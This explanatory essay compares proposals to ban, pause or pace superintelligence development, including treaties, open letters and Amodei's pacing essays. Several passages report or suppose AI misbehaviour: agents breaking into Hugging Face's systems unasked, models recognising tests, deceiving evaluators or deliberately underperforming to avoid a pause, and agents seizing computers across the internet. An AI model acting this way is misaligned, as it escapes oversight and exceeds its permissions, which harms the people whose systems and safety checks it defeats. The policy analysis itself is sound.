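As a first step under Article VI of the treaty, member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. They have a strong position because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China has begun to build its own supply chain, which is another reason the treaty needs China as a member. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision, which gives hesitant governments a reason to sign.

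Article XII deals with governments and other groups that try to build superintelligence anyway. Members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, stop once the threat was over, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

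Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat of attack explicitly because they think this makes an attack less likely to be needed. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But a country outside the treaty has not agreed to accept an attack, and one with nuclear weapons might retaliate. The safeguard against abuse is also weak. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

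Under Article XV, a country must give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters before it can leave the treaty. The remaining members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues only sketch the conditions for lifting its restrictions.

They acknowledge that under a ban the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They respond to the last concern by arguing that carrying on as now is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This answer is only partly convincing, since it assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks unlikely.

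No government is ready to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration and domestic tracking of chips, then moves on to advance notice of large training runs and trials of inspection methods. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss.

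### The Statement on Superintelligence

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until most scientists agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how they would recognise that someone was developing superintelligence, or how much compute they would allow.

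More than 800 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute has since published two conflicting totals, 71,390 on the statement's own page (including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō) and 134,015 in its list of open letters. The larger figure may be more recent.

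The mix of signatories is more unusual than their number. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and evangelical leaders. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

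Like the 2023 pause letter, the call was worded loosely enough to attract a wide range of supporters. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build systems that cannot harm people, and sees this as the way to advance safely towards superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, thinks superintelligent machines are immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes its owners rich from advertising. All three could sign a call to stop for now, but they might disagree about whether development should ever resume.

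Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say might cause human extinction. On this reading, superintelligence would be treated rather like a new medicine, which a company may sell once it has shown that the medicine is safe.

The comparison fits the condition about scientific consensus, but not the one about public support. Regulators do not normally keep a safe medicine off the market until the public wants it, but the statement would keep superintelligence prohibited without public support even if every scientist thought it safe. For now, this matters little in practice. Nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe, so Russell's safety requirement would also stop companies from building one.

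The word "safely" is also open to interpretation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who explained his signature in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, would accept a very low but nonzero risk of extinction. Other signatories might set a different limit, and the statement does not specify one.

### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

The Future of Life Institute collects signatures from the public, while staff at the nonprofit ControlAI write to legislators, ask for a meeting and explain the risk of extinction. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and that it was expanding quickly in Canada and Germany.

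Its longest list of supporters is in Britain. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. ControlAI had needed little more than 160 meetings to get them, though politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than most. Its British subscribers also sent legislators over 10,000 emails, which produced only an estimated five to ten of the signatures. In the House of Lords, the former Labour MP Luciana Berger is leading the campaign, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

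These signatures are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they may seem. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, but asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further, calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

A letter from September 2026 is a better guide to British support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar efforts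 in the United States.

ControlAI has also backed smaller measures. It advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the British government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI says more than ten MPs support the amendment.

Andrea Miotti, who speaks for ControlAI, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because a slower pace would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues themselves think a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. Miotti is more convincing when he says that a delay does not remove the danger if companies still reach superintelligence without knowing how to control it.

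Miotti also says that a ban could allow other AI development, including AI for defence and economic competition. MIRI's draft suggests that this would be difficult, because a limit set early enough to be safe also applies to many systems that are not superintelligent.

### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

Miotti had himself accepted such an early limit two years before MIRI published its draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), he and Akash Wasil proposed the same cap as MIRI, 10²⁴ FLOP. They also proposed regulating systems above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI would start monitoring, and explicitly prohibiting human-level AI, however much compute it needed.

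Their treaty would be easier to bring into force and to leave. It would take effect once any two countries ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. A country could withdraw on six months' notice without giving up its chips. Much of the system would be set up later, since members would promise only to negotiate over an international agency to enforce the rules. MIRI's draft covers in far more detail how to register chips, restrict research and deal with countries that refuse to join.

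The 2023 text is much stricter about models that already exist. It would ban possessing or using any system above the cap, as well as training one, whereas MIRI would let people keep using the AI they already have. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have required its members to withdraw the leading chatbot of the day.

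## How would a conditional treaty work?

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. States would promise in advance to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten thought all existing AI was still far from that point, so the treaty would not have restricted GPT-4 or any other model that existed then.

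### If-then commitments

Barten took the condition from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues that the journal *Science* published in its final form in May 2024. Because they did not know how fast AI would advance, they wanted governments to write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Strict rules might be needlessly heavy if progress slowed, and loose ones would fail if it sped up. Until those laws were ready, they asked companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating the specific safety measures each would take if it found specific dangerous capabilities in its models.

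Many companies now make if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of the safety frameworks that developers publish. A company might promise, for instance, to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can give novices meaningful help in making biological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

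Miotti and Wasil had already criticized such policies in *Taking control* (2023) for letting each company decide how much risk is worth taking and drop its limits if it worries about a competitor. They also objected that the policies presume a model is safe until somebody shows otherwise.

Barten agrees that developers should not make the decision. In a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he said that engineers focus almost entirely on making a system work and often own shares in the company. His treaty would give the decision to public bodies and bind rival companies at the same time. Versions of the text differ on whether it also drops the presumption of safety.

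### What states would sign

The signatories would have to include the United States and China. They would let the AI safety institutes judge danger, because the institutes know how to test models and do not belong to the AI companies. Barten's article listed China among the countries with such an institute. Four months later, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, reported that China had no official one, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. China would therefore have to choose or create a tester first.

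Under the proposal in Barten's article, states would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders, whereas under the 2025 paper's they would pause development of only the model that the institutes had judged too risky. The paper's rule would let a rival with a slightly weaker model carry on until the institutes judged that model too risky as well.

Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or finding new medicines, could continue in any case. Time's version would also let companies develop more general models if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. Barten describes this as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser nuclear figure, the American regulator's goal of keeping the chance of core damage below 0.01% a year.

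Barten's limit applies to each model separately, so even a tiny risk per model adds up. If fifty models (an invented number) each carried a risk of 0.002% a year, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.1% a year and 1% over a decade. A damaged reactor core is also a much smaller disaster than extinction. The larger difficulty is that nobody can yet calculate the risk from a frontier model with anything like this precision.

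Only the pause is conditional. The oversight that Scholefield and colleagues propose would start as soon as the treaty took effect:

- The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. The paper does not suggest a number.
- Developers above the threshold would let the institutes test their models at intervals during training, with some access to the models' inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and how it manages risk.
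- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute they used.

These rules would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Governments would also track chips and allow inspections, and each would have to enforce any pause within its own territory.

### Agreement and disagreement among earlier proposals

Scholefield and colleagues arrived at this design by reviewing proposals made since 2023. The compute limits in those proposals are generally lower than those in national laws. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP and Tolga Bilge 10²³, whereas the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and a vetoed Californian bill both used 10²⁶. Under these proposals, the limit must also change as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil would review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two specialists in compute thresholds, think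 it may need revising every couple of months.

The proposals differ more about what should happen far above the first limit. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory develop models beyond 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone from going beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would hand development over to an international laboratory at 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with steps defined by risk instead of compute. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory. Refusing that exemption seems right for a treaty about loss of control, since a shared laboratory could lose control of a model too.

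Under many proposals, whether a developer may continue would depend on test results, but researchers disagree about what a test should have to prove. Luca Righetti points out that a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. He prefers a controlled trial in which only some amateurs have the model's help, because a clear result might persuade politicians to act. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as companies in other dangerous industries do. They admit that developers cannot yet provide the best kind of evidence, an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions.

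Proposals also differ on the legal form. PauseAI, Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil all want a treaty that creates a new international body. Others prefer a framework convention like the one on climate change, in which states first agree on broad aims and then negotiate the details in separate protocols. Trager and colleagues think standards and trade restrictions could achieve much of what a treaty would. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A more pessimistic group expects any new agreement to take too long and would instead strengthen existing summits, institutes and voluntary codes.

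Scholefield and colleagues chose a treaty because the risks are severe and extend across borders. They also recognise that governments may act only after AI has done visible harm, so they want companies to report incidents even before a treaty exists.

### A promise about tomorrow

Barten's main argument is that people can sign the treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Barten argues that someone who thinks AI will never escape human control has no rational reason to refuse, because they should expect the pause never to begin. Someone who fears an imminent loss of control gets a commitment while there is still time. Each country would also know that if it stopped, the other would have to stop too. Protesters have asked companies to pledge to pause if every rival does the same, whereas the treaty's pause would depend on the findings of public testers.

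This is close to Barten's own position. He supports PauseAI's work but says he would find it hard to pause AI today if he had the power, because current models are probably not dangerous enough and the economic benefits are large. Like the late pause Bostrom favours, a conditional pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study before it began.

Signing would still have drawbacks for a government that doubts AI is dangerous. Audits would begin immediately, developers would have to open their models to outside testers, and the testers might raise a false alarm. A government that is confident AI is harmless has more reason to worry about false alarms. A government that expects to lead the AI race also has a lot to lose, because the treaty might stop it just as its lead became most valuable.

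A commenter on *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Observatory's announcement of its paper, made a similar comparison with climate policy, where the biggest polluters have been reluctant to accept costs they consider disproportionate. In May 2025 Barten conceded that relations between the United States and China were bad for cooperation, but he expected opinion to move towards caution as models became visibly more capable.

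In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure comes with enforcement or verification. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* argues that limits on capability are unlikely but offers some hope for common testing methods. These could help the two countries agree on a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A conditional treaty would need that kind of agreement, so work on it could begin before either government was ready to promise a pause.

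Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a similar pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks the two countries could make it work without trusting each other if each were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

A harder problem is that signatories might not keep the promise. The model that set off the alarm might be the most useful ever built, so its owner would be under great pressure to explain the alarm away. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. The best answer is that states would already have testers inside the companies, records of who owned the chips and a legal duty to act. This is much better than improvising in a crisis, but it helps only if the testers recognise the danger.

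### Tests that miss the danger

Bengio and colleagues, who came up with the if-then commitments, acknowledged that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model may fail a task in the laboratory but manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Even rewording a question can substantially change a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

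This version of the treaty pauses models one at a time, so the institutes would have to judge each model correctly. Suppose their tests missed one dangerous model in ten, and seven companies each trained a dangerous model (both figures are invented). If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model passed would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues warned of this when it was largely a prediction. Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested, and China's latest AI safety guidance lists models that deceive evaluators among the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. A model trying to avoid a pause could behave perfectly for the institutes or hide its abilities, so good results would be least reliable for the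 models that the treaty is meant to catch.

It is also hard to say in advance what should trigger a pause. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagreed about whether "red lines" would work for AI that automates AI research. One complained that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A ban on AI that improves AI, for example, might catch routine software that makes other programs run faster. Another feared that a line drawn too early would obstruct useful work. But a crude rule leaves a company less room to argue, and a former employee of a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

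Bengio and colleagues would allow for missed dangers by leaving large safety margins, so that restrictions begin well before a model seems dangerous. Larger margins would help, but they would also start the pause sooner and make the treaty less attractive to governments that do not want to pause yet. Scholefield and colleagues would add audits of the developer's security and management to the tests. They would also let the institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below set limits.

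When the podcast's hosts asked Barten what would happen if people disputed the tests, he replied that governments should weigh safety against economic benefit, because developers are biased. That would address bias, but impartial testers using the same poor tests would miss the same problems. Advocates of a ban see weak tests as a reason to prohibit superintelligence now. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, makes this case, arguing that testing models before release falls far short of what is needed.

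### From the alarm to the stop

Even a good test doesn't help if the company stops too late. Under the 2025 proposal, the institutes would have to run their tests, interpret the results and reach a decision. A government would then have to order the company to stop, and the company would have to obey. The paper sets no deadline for any of these steps.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in under three hours. If tests were a month apart, an interval assumed here for illustration, it could add 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to a model's training between two tests, about 26 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The treaty could limit this by requiring more frequent tests, or by forbidding the developer to continue training until each test was complete, but either rule would slow training from the first day.

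Barten wrote in Time that another breakthrough like the transformer might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. He later told the podcast that he hoped for gradual progress and that very fast progress would be dangerous. His treaty works best if AI becomes more capable in steps small enough for the institutes to follow. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, taking a few weeks too long to make a decision may leave months of preparation worth little.

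More recently, Dario Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with continuous access to training, and that checkpoints take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express. This would speed up testing because evaluators would no longer have to wait for a company to hand over a model. An article in The Korea Times instead calls for slowing development first, so that governments have time to build verification, independent testing and incident monitoring systems. Its argument is hard to dismiss if the institutes are not ready, because a conditional treaty would otherwise depend on testers who were still learning their job.

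### When the testers cannot agree

Suppose an American company is halfway through training a model. The American institute tests whether it can hack or copy itself, and finds nothing alarming. British testers suspect that the model is deliberately underperforming. Their Chinese counterparts cannot examine it because they lack American security clearance, and they do not trust an American summary. In practice, Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so they would have to accept one another's results.

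If the institutes are undecided about whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, training would probably continue. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes "determine" that it does.

By contrast, a prohibition with exit conditions would stay in force if the testers disagreed. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, and disagreement among the testers would show that there was none.

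| Text | What someone must show | If the testers cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | The institutes must find the risk unacceptable before a pause | Training probably continues |
| Time | The developer must show a regulator that the risk is below about 0.002% a year | Training stops unless the regulator accepts the developer's evidence |
| PauseAI, 2024 version | Safety "can be guaranteed" | Training stays banned |
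| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Development of superintelligence stays banned |

Under the 2025 version of the conditional treaty, development continues unless it is shown to be dangerous, whereas a prohibition keeps it stopped until it is shown to be safe. A prohibition would delay whatever good the model in the example might do if it is safe, but the conditional treaty would let the developer carry on if the model is dangerous, perhaps past the point where anyone could stop it. People who think that allowing a dangerous model to go ahead could end humanity will want the developer to have to prove safety, even if they consider that outcome unlikely.

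A conditional treaty could work this way too. Bengio and colleagues would make developers demonstrate that powerful systems are safe, rather than presume safety until somebody proves otherwise. Demonstrating safety should be easier for systems with limited abilities. In Time, Barten also put that burden on developers of general AI. On the podcast, he described the trigger as a model that comes close to a dangerous capability before anyone has conclusively solved alignment. With that wording, the institutes would need to agree only on what the model could do, and any doubt about its alignment would count in favour of a pause.

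The simplest fix would be to bar developers above the threshold from continuing unless the institutes explicitly approve. The treaty would then need a voting rule, which the 2025 paper does not provide. If approval had to be unanimous, Chinese and American testers could each stop training runs by the other country's companies. If a majority were enough, either country might be outvoted on a matter of national security. Governments willing to sign the original version because they never expected the pause to bind them would have good reason to refuse this one.

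## Why do company insiders want to slow down but not stop?

A conditional treaty would need tests, inspectors and voting rules that do not exist yet. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to start developing these now and decide later whether to use them. Many signatories build the systems they worry about, and their letter does not ask anyone to stop.

### The letter of 28 July

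The letter came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but it alarmed people across the industry.

The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They think society may need to buy time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

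OpenAI has felt the pressure they describe, since every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) writes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The testers reported that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests, but OpenAI still released it.

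The letter had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and 1,224 when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that the count passed 1,300 in early August. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

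Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, searched the list on the first evening and compared it with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

The LinkedIn totals are rough and include people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Senior staff were also more likely to sign. Still, at least nine in ten employees at each company had not signed by that evening, and about half of the signatures came from Anthropic, which has long talked about the dangers of AI. The letter is good evidence of worry among prominent insiders but weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

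The signatories also disagree about what should come next. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao believes humanity must slow the race to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, says the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to fight any pause that risks becoming permanent.

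Company insiders also disagree on who should start. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with more public information about how American companies train their strongest models and use them internally.

Many people who signed the 2023 request for a pause did not expect or even want one. The 2026 request is easier to sign sincerely because it asks for the means to slow down, which people can want whether they hope to slow down today or never. But this leaves "pace" very vague. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as adjusting the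 speed of development to what institutions can cope with. He prefers this to a pause, which he thinks would leave the world in a worse position when development resumed. He also complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice.

### Soares's criticism of the wording

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and found it too soft. Its first sentence describes a possible "dramatically better future" that "is not guaranteed". Soares thinks the real disagreement among experts is whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He says that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

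He approves of the warning about automated research and the admission that society might need to buy time. He objects to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He thinks "emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous. A member of the public may read it as models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory may be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He dismisses the other two reasons for buying time, developing security measures and strengthening oversight, because he does not expect either to restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

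Soares would have had the letter say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that sentence, but thinks many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". He defends the letter's mention of security and oversight, since measures can be necessary without being sufficient.

Soares is right that the letter's calm tone hides how frightened some signatories are. Gao's comment on the same page compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But Soares's own version also asks only for an option. He and the organisers differ over whether that option should include a full stop, which the letter leaves open. Despite his complaints, he called the request itself pretty decent and said he was glad the statement existed.

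### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

On 12 September, six weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, not just to prepare to slow it. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not want companies to halt training or technical progress.

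Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

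This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but safety work involves more than laboratory research. The 2023 letter also called for regulators, audits and shared protocols, and governments could have worked on all of them without stronger models. Amodei's argument could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. He therefore needs further reasons to slow down now, and he gives two.

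One reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since found evidence of this inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research.

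Amodei's other reason is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that incident, could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from an incident with minor consequences, and better alignment or security could prove him wrong. But he says similar, less severe incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so a company cannot safely assume that only OpenAI has the problem.

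### Amodei's three steps

The September essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately and planned to give its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’*.

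Evaluators can spot problems during training only if they get the access they were meant to have. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators some access, but not full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals from making some of these agreements, so the government might have to exempt them. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

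He also wants the democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, because he argues that Chinese projects will otherwise overtake them. He therefore supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down.

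The lead may also shrink less than Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not build on American work. They learn from American models and from methods that American companies have already tested, so slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy.

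Amodei's third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The second step could make such an agreement harder to reach, because China may see little reason to cooperate with governments that are trying to keep it behind.

### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, host embedded evaluators, and let government agencies or licensed outsiders test their models. The government could stop a company from training or releasing a model that was too dangerous, and a model that crossed a capability threshold would have to be correspondingly safer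 and more secure.

The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is what he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks no company should let a model build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently.

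He would set a limit between these extremes. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research into making AI more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, which gives them a short head start. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and will hold back general releases of new frontier models until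 it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait or the delay, as Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect of each measure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

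| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
| Wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid acceleration | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research carries on | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

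A waiting period slows research by making researchers rely on older models. As an invented example, suppose a company's newest model would make its research twice as fast, while the previous one would make it only 1.5 times as fast. During the wait, the company would work at three-quarters of the speed the newest model would allow. It would therefore finish its next model later, and that model would have its own waiting period. This may be why the estimated delay is longer for the second milestone, which comes after AI has taken over more of the research.

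Delaying a single training run does much less. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the delayed run may produce a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

All these figures are medians from very wide ranges. The assumption about small improvements also favors Amodei's proposal, which would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count. If AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, a rule that restricts its help will also delay progress less. The group expects faster progress than many others who worry about rapid progress. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group does.

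In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop them, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which would make the trial far more effective than Lifland expects. Even so, he finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

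Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic, though, because the leading American companies are, as Amodei points out, rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays alone can therefore lose much of its lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI, so its sacrifice may not make anyone much safer. This is a good reason to want the same rule for every company. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day trial, partly because it lets Anthropic practise.

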